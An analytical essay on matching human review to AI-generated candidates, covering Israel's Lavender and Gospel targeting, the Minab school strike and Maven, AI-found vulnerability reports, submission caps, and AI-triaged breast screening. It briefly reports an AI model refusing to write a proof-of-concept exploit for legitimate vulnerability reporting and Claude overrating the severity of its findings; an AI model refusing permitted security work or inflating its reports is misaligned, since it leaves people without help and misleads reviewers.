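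The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of confirmed militants eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It also denied using any AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

Elliott thinks the army's point about directives and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, since the army describes how the process should work and the officers describe how it worked in the first weeks of the war. The army's denial of prediction is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and he insisted that people made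 the decisions. Abraham's publications obtained footage of the lecture.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems. Until then, it helps to track who gave each figure and what it covers.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets a day, against 50 a year | Aviv Kochavi, former IDF chief of staff, in an interview | A whole unit's output in the 2021 operation |
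| 15,000 targets struck | The IDF's spokesperson | The first 35 days of the war |
| 37,000 names | Four unnamed officers | The list at its largest |
| 90% accuracy | Unnamed officers | A sample of several hundred names |
| 20 seconds per name | One unnamed officer, B. | His own checks on suspected junior militants |

### How many proposals there were

People often quote Kochavi's figure of 100 targets a day as Gospel's output. In the passage that +972 Magazine reproduces, he was describing the Targets Administrative Division, a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers that uses AI, and he didn't name Gospel. His comparison with 50 targets a year also makes the new unit look more productive than it should, because the 50 refers to certain periods in the past and the 100 to eleven days of fighting, when any army searches harder for targets. Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in 51 days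 in 2014, five years before the unit existed, so it already had far more than 50 to draw on.

Strike totals give a better idea of the change. +972 Magazine collected them for five operations.

| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | about 190 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
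| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Officers told the magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value within three weeks in both 2014 and 2021. In 2023 it attacked targets at about three times the 2021 rate for five weeks. Earlier that year, a senior official had told the Jerusalem Post that for the first time, AI was letting the army generate targets faster than it attacked them. If so, AI had removed the bottleneck of finding targets. By mid-December the military had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said its Gospel AI system found enemy fighters quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but critics called the system unproven.

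A strike total is only a minimum for the number of proposals, because it leaves out those that reviewers rejected. Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic who defends the IDF's process, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes send a machine-proposed target back, which could mean one in five or one in a thousand. Outsiders would learn more about the review from the share sent back than from any description of the procedure, and publishing it would reveal nothing about a particular target.

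### How long a lawyer could have looked

Elliott estimated how long lawyers could spend reviewing each target. The Israeli air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Mimran thought 50 lawyers on rotation was close to the maximum for the command responsible for Gaza. Allowing for shifts, other duties and lawyers not yet called up, Elliott assumed that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any time. Each lawyer would then have just under 17 minutes per target, and he thought diligent review at that pace was implausible.

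The result depends heavily on the number of lawyers on duty, which is Elliott's guess, and on the strike count, which is also uncertain. +972 Magazine cites another official total, the IDF spokesperson's figure of 2,687 targets for the first five days, or about 22 an hour. The two totals may count different things.

| Lawyers on duty | Minutes per target at 36 an hour | Minutes per target at 22 an hour |
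|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 10 | 17 | 27 |
| 25 | 42 | 67 |

Eight minutes is hardly enough to read a file, while an hour could be enough for a real legal opinion. So the calculation shows that the staffing figure, which a legislator could ask for, matters most, but it doesn't establish that review was a formality.

Cox raised a more basic objection, that the law doesn't require a lawyer to see every file. He calls legal review of each one a best practice when staffing allows, but says a force in large-scale combat may have to rely on commanders trained by lawyers. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October who needed urgent protection, so few of those targets can have been too urgent to examine. Cox's own experience also shows the value of legal review. He took part in thousands of reviews, very often found problems that a non-specialist would have missed, and several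 times prevented a strike that he says would have killed civilians.

Elliott and Cox also disagree about who should check targets. Elliott wants a firewall between the intelligence staff who propose a target and the operations staff who strike it, so that the people who want to strike don't also decide who deserves it. Cox says the two groups work together for good reason, and that separating them would put civilians in more danger. Cox may be right about sharing information, but reviewers are less likely to reject a proposal from their own team, so an investigator should ask who could reject a target and whom they answered to.

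Counting only lawyers also leaves out the analysts. With hundreds of people in the targeting unit, the army could in principle have spent several hours of staff time on each target it struck. But an outsider could not have told from staff numbers alone how the unit worked. One member told +972 Magazine that they worked from a checklist, had no time to look deeply and believed their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

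### What 20 seconds per name implies

Abraham reports that Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name. At that rate, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Elliott points out that the IDF has not explicitly denied the 20-second figure.

Reviewers seem to have had time to check each name for longer, despite the volume. B. said he did dozens of names a day. Sixty names would take 20 minutes at 20 seconds each, or five hours at five minutes each. Spending ten minutes on every name on the list would take about 6,200 hours, which a hundred people working ten-hour days could finish in about six days. Reviewers may have had other duties, and even ten minutes is far less than officers spent in the "incrimination" process of earlier wars, when they cross-checked the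 evidence on each person.

The short check seems instead to have been a decision not to spend more time on junior suspects. Another officer told Abraham that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower and time, and that he was willing to accept the machine's margin of error, including civilian deaths.

B. also said that superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets, and that on days when no name had a high enough rating, they attacked at a lower threshold. This is the reverse of the queues at software projects, because the military had spare capacity to attack, which put pressure on the officers checking names. A third officer remembered thousands of names waiting, so the spare capacity may have varied from week to week.

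Abraham also reports that once the army had approved wide use of Lavender, officers had to treat its output almost as an order and had no duty to examine the raw intelligence behind it. This differs from automation bias because commanders had told reviewers to accept the output, so an inquiry that blamed individual reviewers would be investigating the wrong people. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200 had described a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them, although he also wrote that the decision to attack would remain a human one.

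B. said that permission to strike also depended on an assessment of expected civilian harm, so the review involved more than the 20 seconds. Two officers told Abraham that in the early weeks this meant a preset allowance of up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The fuller copy of his article at TRANSCEND Media Service adds that officers used inaccurate automatic tools to estimate how many people were in a house, whereas in earlier wars staff spent a lot of time verifying the number. The IDF denies this too and says it weighs the expected harm individually for each target.

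### Where the figure of 3,700 errors comes from

Officers told Abraham that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. That rate may not apply to the total of 37,000, though commentators often combine the two figures to say that the system wrongly marked 3,700 people.

The 90% figure comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff manually examined a random sample of several hundred names that Lavender had selected. It is therefore a positive predictive value and does not measure how many militants the system missed. Checking a random sample was the right method, and few organisations in other fields do it. But if the sample had 300 names, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000.

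The list may also have changed after the check. According to B., it peaked at 37,000 names, and its size changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, Lavender included police officers and civil defence workers. As with any detector, names added by lowering the threshold are less likely to be right. Suppose the staff sampled a list of 20,000 names and found 90% correct, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 names, 70% of them correct. The full list would contain 7,100 errors. If they sampled the broadest list, the shorter ones probably contained a smaller share of errors. Nobody has published the threshold at which the staff took the sample, or whether they repeated the check when it changed.

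The 90% accuracy figure is also ambiguous. Abraham describes it in one place as accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere writes that 10% of those marked were not members of its military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and many people worked for it without fighting. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted such employees as correct identifications.

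A rough comparison supports this doubt. The Guardian cites prewar American and Israeli estimates that Hamas's military wing had 25,000 to 30,000 people. If 90% of the 37,000 names were correct, Lavender had identified 33,300 fighters, more than the highest estimate for the whole wing. Lavender also looked for members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, who may account for the difference, but only if the system found a very large share of the fighters in both groups. It is at least as likely that the 90% included people whom a stricter definition would leave out.

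The 3,700 figure counts names on a list, not deaths, and the army did not strike everyone on it. In a later part of Abraham's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, an officer called E. says that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Other officers recall that approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war and that the list expanded greatly some weeks later. If E. is right, many of the 37,000 names may never have led to a strike. But the army often attacked people at home, so a strike on one wrong name could kill a whole household. To settle which officers remember correctly, an investigator would need to know when each name was added and when each strike took place.

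So 3,700 is best read as a rough count of the wrong names on the list when it was longest, by the army's own loose standard. The number of people on it who were not fighters could be considerably higher.

### What a check of the person's sex can catch

According to Abraham's sources, the only human check on junior suspects before bombing a house was to confirm that the suspect was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said it takes little time to tell a man's voice from a woman's, which suggests that reviewers listened to phone calls.

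Such a check removes only women. It would halve the errors only if half of the people marked by mistake were women, but the sources mostly describe other mistakes. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, and residents who shared a militant's name and nickname. B. said most errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. A reviewer who heard a man's voice on that phone would approve the name.

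This is a shared error, because Lavender linked the phone to the militant and the reviewer listened to the same phone. Five minutes with the same recordings might not help much either. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a sighting of the man or a record that the phone had changed hands. The army may have had such evidence for some names. An outsider could ask what share of the approved files the reviewer had checked against at least one source that Lavender had not used.

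The same problem may affect the sample of several hundred names. The Guardian reports that Unit 8200 cross-checked Lavender's predictions but does not specify what it checked them against. If the staff relied on the same phone data, they would have counted a man carrying his militant brother's phone as a correct result, and the 90% accuracy figure would be too high for a second reason.

The rejection rate is useful here, as it is for spotting automation bias. If one name in ten was wrong, as the army believed, a rejection rate of 1% would mean reviewers approved at least nine out of ten wrong names.

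### Who looked afterwards

The IDF says that exceptional incidents are thoroughly examined. That leaves out the case that matters most for measuring errors. When the army strikes the wrong man at home and records him as a dead militant, the strike doesn't look exceptional to the people who ordered it.

The IDF also says that commanders judge proportionality on what they knew before a strike, not on its results in hindsight. That is a reasonable legal standard for an individual commander, but assessing the quality of the review requires looking at the results. The army measured accuracy on a sample before it approved Lavender, so a legislator can ask whether it ever checked names after the strikes.

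Casualty totals can't establish how often the army picked the wrong men. By 23 November 2023, the Hamas-run government in Gaza had counted 14,800 dead, more than two-thirds of them women and children, and Israel estimated that it had killed 1,000 to 3,000 armed militants. These figures, from +972 Magazine, would make militants between 7% and 20% of the dead, though some dead militants lay uncounted under rubble and in tunnels. A low share could mean that the army often picked the wrong men, or that it picked the right ones and accepted that their families would die with them. Both are serious, but only the first means the army misidentified its targets.

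Outsiders can learn more from individual strikes. The army said it was aiming at a mosque where there were Hamas operatives when it bombed a market area in Jabaliya refugee camp on 9 October 2023, but Amnesty International found no mosque nearby in satellite images. A strike the next day killed 40 people in Gaza City, and Amnesty established that a Hamas member did live in the building but was out at the time. These findings suggest that the army's record of the place was wrong in the first case and its record of the person was out of date in the second. Such investigations can show how a review failed, but not how often reviews fail, because outsiders tend to investigate the worst strikes.

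### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, reportedly killing more than 120 children. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

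The Pentagon has not released its investigation. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises an account that Bloomberg published in September, based on officials who knew the findings. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base, and a playground and sports markings that had appeared years before the strike. At least some intelligence analysts had noticed, but nobody entered what they saw into the main database used for targeting.

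By this account, the military already had the information that should have stopped the strike. Someone had checked the site correctly, but the correction never reached the record that the next people relied on. To find the problem, an investigator would have had to trace what happened to that correction. Counting the analysts who reviewed the site, or the time they spent, would not have exposed it.

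The officials described a chain of four failures: outdated intelligence, an incorrect classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, mainly the Maven Smart System, which American commands use to assess possible targets. A week before Chennamkulath's article, his newspaper reported that UN-backed experts had cited possible American war crimes in the strikes on Iran. That legal judgement is separate from the question of what role AI played.

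### Two readings of the same failures

On one reading, people and an old database failed, and AI was incidental. The wrong label was years old, and any process that relied on it could have selected the school. In 1999, before such systems existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the director of the CIA told Congress that none of the databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct location. Staffing may have mattered too. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon planned to close its offices for reducing civilian harm, whose staff might have pushed for such corrections.

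On the other reading, the pace and the reliance on AI removed chances to catch the old error. The playground was visible from above, so a planner with time to open a recent image might have seen it. A busy officer has little reason to look further at a site that a platform presents with a clear military label among many others. The officials' account partly supports this reading, because it lists compressed timelines and reliance on AI as separate failures.

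The two readings are compatible, since the label explains why the school was on the list and the pace may explain why nobody took it off. But they call for different remedies. If the database was the whole problem, correcting it would be enough, even at the same pace. If pace mattered too, the next error in the records would also be missed. Several facts in the unreleased inquiry could help show whether pace mattered.

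| Fact | Would suggest that people and the database failed | Would suggest that pace and AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| When planners last reviewed the site | Well before the campaign, with time to spare | A review fell due and staff skipped it to keep up |
| Where the analysts' observation went | Into files that targeting staff had never read | Into files that staff used to read before Maven |
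| What the approving officer saw | The same wrong label in every source | A summary in Maven, with recent images available but unopened |
| What happened to similar sites in slower campaigns | Outdated entries got through about as often | Reviewers caught most of them |

The first row may be the most revealing. Armies usually prepare targets for the first day of a campaign in advance. If planners approved the Minab site weeks earlier, the speed of events on 28 February explains little, and "compressed timelines" would have to refer to the planning period. If they added it in the last hours, the second reading becomes much stronger.

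Critics of Maven cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The figure measures image recognition two years before the strike, and officials say the error at Minab was a wrong database entry, not a misread image. The figure would become relevant if the inquiry found that staff had left the examination of images to Maven.

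### A system that can flag but not correct

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which supplies the software, made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

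The use of public information may be the most valuable of these changes because it can contradict the military's own records, whereas rechecking the same database would have turned up the same label. The stricter rules on refreshing targets directly address the age of the record.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. A person has to do that, and at Minab that step failed after analysts had already noticed the change. Software that flags thousands of inconsistencies could make the problem worse if nobody has time to resolve them. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old or wrong intelligence could cause deadly errors.

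Pentagon officials stress that Maven neither selects nor removes targets on its own. That explains who decides, but not how many flags Maven has raised since the changes, how many an analyst has settled, or how long a confirmed error stays in the database. Congress could ask for those three numbers without learning the location of any target. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) addressed what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

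Congress could also ask the military to run the revised Maven on the records as they stood on 27 February 2026. If it flags the Minab school, the evidence needed to spare the school was available to the system that day. If it doesn't, the changes have not fixed the failure that prompted them. Either way, the test would show how many other sites on the list had the same kind of outdated entry, and investigators could then find out what happened to them.

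## Matching the number of candidates to the capacity to check them

When flags arrive faster than reviewers can check them, a manager can reduce the number of flags, choose among them or add checking capacity. Most remedies reduce false positives but increase misses, which are harder to notice. The table lists eight remedies in roughly the order a manager would try them.

| Remedy | What it costs | Error it makes worse |
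|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | Time to compare flags | Misses, when two different flaws look alike |
| Demand proof | Work for whoever raises the flag | Misses of true items that are hard to prove |
| Rank by expected harm | A score that someone must test and maintain | Misses and delays at the bottom of the list |
| Raise the threshold | Almost nothing | Misses just below the threshold |
| Cap each source | Identity checks and disputes | Misses from good sources that submit a lot |
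| Add reviewers | Pay and training | Both kinds, while new reviewers learn |
| Let a second AI triage | Computing, and tests on settled cases | Misses that no person sees, and shared errors |
| Slow the first stage | Findings that come late or never | Misses in whatever the search skips |

### Duplicates and proof

Removing duplicate reports loses information only when the matches are wrong. Two different flaws can crash a program in the same function, and a tool that compares crash messages may merge their reports. The maintainer then fixes one flaw, closes the group and leaves the other unfixed. To guard against this, the maintainer can keep the test case from every report and run them all against the fix.

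Asking for proof moves work from the reviewer to whoever reports a flaw. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects such as Kubernetes, tells people who report flaws to include a *proof of concept*, code that exploits the flaw. Reports without one get low priority. Its contributors have received proofs that don't compile and proofs that never run the application. Other proofs copy part of the project's code into a new program and attack the copy, which can fool a hurried maintainer because the attack appears to work. Maintainers should therefore run each proof against the real program, through its normal interface.

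A working proof doesn't show that the flaw matters. CNCF also advises projects to publish a *threat model*, a description of the attacks they try to prevent and the behaviour they don't count as a flaw. For example, if a program already requires administrator rights, a report that it lets users do what administrators can do is out of scope. Reporters or their AI tools can check the threat model before submitting a report.

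The drawback of requiring proof is that a real flaw may be hard to prove. In 2024 the PHP team knew of no way to use one flaw to run code, so a strict demand for proof would have put it at the bottom of the list. Two years later, that flaw forced an emergency release. CNCF also notes that an AI model may refuse to write an exploit, so the reporter has to write it by hand.

Academic reviewers face a related problem, because AI now lets people write papers they don't understand. An editor at TMLR, a machine-learning journal, invited authors to discuss ten submissions that were headed for rejection, and most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their work. The editor chose papers that already looked weak, so the result is limited evidence about submissions in general.

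STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks every author team for a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. That could save reviewers hours on a paper nobody understands, but it could also lead them to reject a correct proof because its author explains it badly. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, raises the worry that judging papers by the video will hurt non-native English speakers.

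### Careful review of a few flags or quick review of all

Even after the duplicates and unproven flags are removed, there may be too many flags to check thoroughly. Suppose 1,000 remain, 300 of them true, and the reviewers have 100 hours. They can spend half an hour on each of 200 flags or six minutes on each of the 1,000. The tool ranks flags fairly well, so the top 200 include 140 of the true ones.

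| | Careful review of the top 200 | Hurried review of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True flags passed | 133 | 210 |
| False flags passed | 3 | 280 |
| True flags missed | 167 | 90 |
| Share of passed flags that are real | 98% | 43% |

Hurried review leads to 77 more right actions and 277 more wrong ones than careful review. Careful review is therefore better when the harm from one wrong action is more than about 0.28 (77 ÷ 277) of the benefit from one right action. A needless software fix may waste a few hours, while a necessary one may prevent a break-in, so hurried review could be the better choice there. When the action is surgery or an air strike, the harm from a wrong action is far above that threshold, so careful review is better.

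That comparison assumes that the next stage can act on everything it receives. Suppose the people who write the fixes can handle only 200 flags. Hurried review sends them 490, and if they choose 200 without knowing which are real, they fix about 86 true flaws. Careful review sends them 136, and they fix 133 true flaws. Careful review is then better even if a wrong fix does no harm beyond the time it takes.

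The result also depends on how good the ranking is. If the scores were useless, the top 200 flags would contain only 60 true ones, and careful review would pass 57 of them and 7 false ones. The break-even point would rise from 0.28 to about 0.56. A team can test its ranking by checking some low-ranked flags.

Ranking flags by expected harm (the chance that a flag is real multiplied by the damage if it is) changes which ones come first. A flag with a 90% chance of being real and £1,000 of possible damage has an expected harm of £900. A flag with a 10% chance and £100,000 of possible damage has an expected harm of £10,000, so it goes first, although it is probably false. Reviewers will then reject more flags, and a manager who judges the tool by its positive predictive value will think it has got worse.

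The damage estimate is often the less reliable half of the score. Claude rated far more of its findings high or critical than maintainers did, and if nearly every finding is rated critical, the ratings don't help decide which to check first. CNCF suggests that projects regularly review their past fixes to see whether they gave low-impact flaws too much priority, since that would encourage people to report more of them.

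### Setting the threshold by capacity

Reviewers stop somewhere on a ranked list, and that point is the threshold. To set it by capacity, a manager works out how many flags the team can check carefully, then picks a score cutoff that lets through somewhat fewer, because queues grow sharply when a team has almost no spare time. A team that can check 50 flags a day might aim for 40.

Expected benefit and harm should set the lowest acceptable score. Matching the number of candidates to checking capacity should only ever raise the threshold above that minimum. In Gaza, by one officer's account, spare capacity led the army to lower its threshold.

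The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has openly raised its threshold for discussing grant applications. Its review committees usually discuss about half of them, but NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) keeps that share at 30% to 35% in most meetings. More than 35,000 applications were already under review for the January 2027 round. For 35,000 applications, the usual share would mean 17,500 discussions, and the new one would mean 10,500 to 12,250.

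NIH introduced the change to catch up on meetings missed when government funding lapsed in 2025, and kept it because of the record number of applications. It doesn't say why the number has risen, so it's unclear whether AI is the reason. Two features limit the harm to strong applications that miss out on discussion. Every application still gets written critiques from three reviewers, so only discussion is scarcer. NIH also labels applications in the middle third competitive and can still fund them without a discussion, whereas a simple cut-off would have rejected them.

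### Sharing out mammograms by AI score

Breast screening is the best-tested example of using an AI score to decide how much review each item gets. Many programmes have two radiologists read every scan, although more than 99% of the women have no cancer. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The radiologists could also use the AI to help detect cancers.

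Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to this arrangement or to standard double reading without AI (*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025).

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, summarises the results published in 2025. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 found without it. Their reading workload was 44% lower, which implies that roughly one scan in eight had a second reader. False positives did not rise significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists called back 2.2% of women when using AI and 2.0% without it. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

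The number of cancers detected doesn't show how many the radiologists missed, so the researchers waited for *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening fails to detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

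The 12% fall could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial aimed to show that the interval cancer rate would be no more than 20% higher with AI, and narrowly did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

So dropping about seven in eight of the second readings did not produce the feared extra misses, at least in this setting. AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, cautions that the trial covered one screening round in one country and that less experienced radiologists might do worse.

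### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of a larger group in ordinary practice. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists screened 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each could choose whether to use AI software on a given scan. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert called the *safety net* showed where to look again. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

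| | AI used by at least one radiologist | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back per 1,000, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women called back per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before the adjustment, radiologists using AI found 8% more cancers and called back 16% more women. After it, they found 17.6% more cancers and called back slightly fewer women. Some adjustment is clearly needed, because radiologists used the AI viewer more often on scans that the AI considered normal, and because the mix of radiologists differed between the groups. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method on a comparison where the AI could have had no effect and found almost no effect. But this test could have missed a distortion of up to about 10%, so MASAI, which randomly assigned women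 to screening with or without AI, is the stronger evidence on detection.

PRAIM is more informative about the scans that the AI clears. The AI tagged 154,891 scans in the AI group as normal. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of these to a joint discussion and called back 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. Skipping the normal-tagged scans would have spared those 1,905 women further tests but missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers that radiologists found. In the researchers' model of that policy, detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women were called back.

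The true loss may be larger than 20. Radiologists working without AI found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans that the AI would have tagged as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. Radiologists who could see the tags found 0.13 per 1,000 among scans tagged as normal. The counts are small, so chance may explain much of the difference, and so may the radiologists' choice of when to use the software. But the difference would also be expected if a "normal" tag made radiologists look less carefully, and their median reading time was 16 seconds for a tagged scan, compared with 30 for an unclassified one.

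### Cancers that would never have done harm

Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. *Overdiagnosis* means finding a real cancer that would never have troubled the patient, who then undergoes unnecessary treatment. The laboratory confirms the cancer, so it isn't a false positive, and no test can tell which patients were overdiagnosed. A process that counts confirmed findings will therefore record every overdiagnosis as a success. Real software bugs that no attacker could reach are a milder equivalent.

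PRAIM gives some grounds for concern. Radiologists using AI found one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these additional cancers were *ductal carcinoma in situ*, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk duct and may never do so. Detection of these rose by 68%, while detection of invasive cancers rose by 8%, which could be due to chance. Among invasive cancers, the rise was clearest for the slowest-growing grade.

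The Swedish evidence is more reassuring. The expert panel argues that the additional cancers found in MASAI reflect a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ, and that there were fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75) than without it (89).

In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, and 0.21 fewer per 1,000 appeared later as interval cancers. So only about 15% of the additional cancers would have surfaced before the next screening round. The rest may be cancers that the next round would have found, in which case the women gained time, or cancers that would never have caused harm. If the next round would have found them, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the other group at that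 round. If they find as many, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation.

The higher sensitivity can't settle this, because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a detection when screening finds it and can never appear as a miss. If half of MASAI's additional findings were overdiagnoses, excluding them would lower sensitivity with AI from 80.5% to about 79%, still above the other group's 73.8%. Overdiagnosis on that scale would reduce the benefit in lives saved but explain little of the gain in sensitivity.

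### Why screening is a favourable case

The AI in these studies shared out a fixed number of scans. A screening programme decides how many women to invite, so faster reading doesn't produce more scans, whereas a faster search for software flaws produces more reports. Radiologists also know roughly how many cancers to expect per 1,000 women, which makes a sudden change easy to spot. Health services record the cancers that appear later, so they can eventually count the misses. Unlike software security, screening also has no attackers studying how to avoid detection.

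Even here, the threshold needs updating. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past scans from five services in Britain's National Health Service, where it found more cancers than the first human reader. When the researchers ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate the threshold because the new scans differed from the old ones.

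A software update can also change the workload. In Norwegian data, the version of the AI that MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. A programme that updates its software without rechecking the threshold would be following a different policy from the one MASAI tested.

### Limits on what each source may submit

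A cap on submissions does not require scoring them. Conferences have tried caps on a large scale since AI made papers easier to write. STOC allows each author at most five submissions for its 2027 meeting. It received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecasts 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list that STOC posted after the November deadline contained 1,665.

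That is above the forecast and about twice the usual number. Some of those papers will have dropped out since, because STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. The cap may have prevented a larger rise, but nobody can tell, because STOC also ended anonymous submission and made submissions public that year.

Figures from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, suggest why capping submissions per author does little to reduce the total. ICLR now limits authors to 20 papers each, but fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that number the year before. It also allows authors only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of the previous year's papers had no qualified author, and about 40% of those had authors who submitted more than one such paper. With about 20,000 papers that year, the rule would have affected at most about 1,600. Submissions for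 2027 then rose to 60,000, by STOC's count.

A cap on submissions per source works when a few sources send most of the items. *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), from ACL Rolling Review, the service that reviews papers for computational linguistics conferences, reports that 38% of its roughly 17,000 submissions in May 2026 came from authors with no publication record that it could find. Most authors who brought no reviewer had submitted only one paper, so even a limit of one paper per author would not have prevented the surge.

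NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from each investigator since September 2025, as UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions* explains, but it still received a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 round.

Caps also turn away good work. According to the blog post on STOC's rules, a limit of five may hurt students whose adviser is active, because their joint papers count toward the adviser's limit. ICLR found that papers without a qualified reviewer were accepted at about half the usual rate, but many of them were excellent. ICLR also admits that its one-paper rule gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell or trade authorship on papers they didn't write, and says it is watching for this.

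Open-source projects tend instead to limit who can report vulnerabilities, based on each person's record. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, usually receives six or seven vulnerability reports a month, but it received more than 30 between mid-December and mid-January, compared with three in the same weeks a year earlier. In *AI is stress-testing open source security. It’s time to step up*, the OpenJS Foundation says the project now requires reporters to have a minimum Signal score, which rates their earlier reports on the platform HackerOne. People without a score can ask for help on the foundation's Slack channel. The foundation gives no figures for what happened after the change.

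Unlike a flat cap, a score of this kind lets a proven researcher send ten reports while holding back a stranger who sends ten. But it also holds back newcomers whose first report is real. Security teams can apply the same idea to their own detection rules by limiting alerts from any rule that is nearly always wrong. A hard daily limit is risky, though, because an attacker who learns of it could trigger the rule with harmless traffic until the limit is reached, then act.

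### More reviewers

Near full capacity, adding a few reviewers greatly reduces delay. In the earlier queue example, a team that could check 50 candidates a day and received 49 finished each one an average of a day after it arrived. If the team could check 60 a day, the average would fall to about a tenth of a day.

Additional reviewers find fewer true flags because they work further down the list. In the example of 1,000 flags, careful review of the top 200 found 133 true ones, or one every 45 minutes. Suppose the next 200 contain 60 true flags. A second team with another 100 hours would find 57 of them, or one every hour and three quarters. A manager can keep hiring until paying reviewers to find another true flag costs more than the flag is worth.

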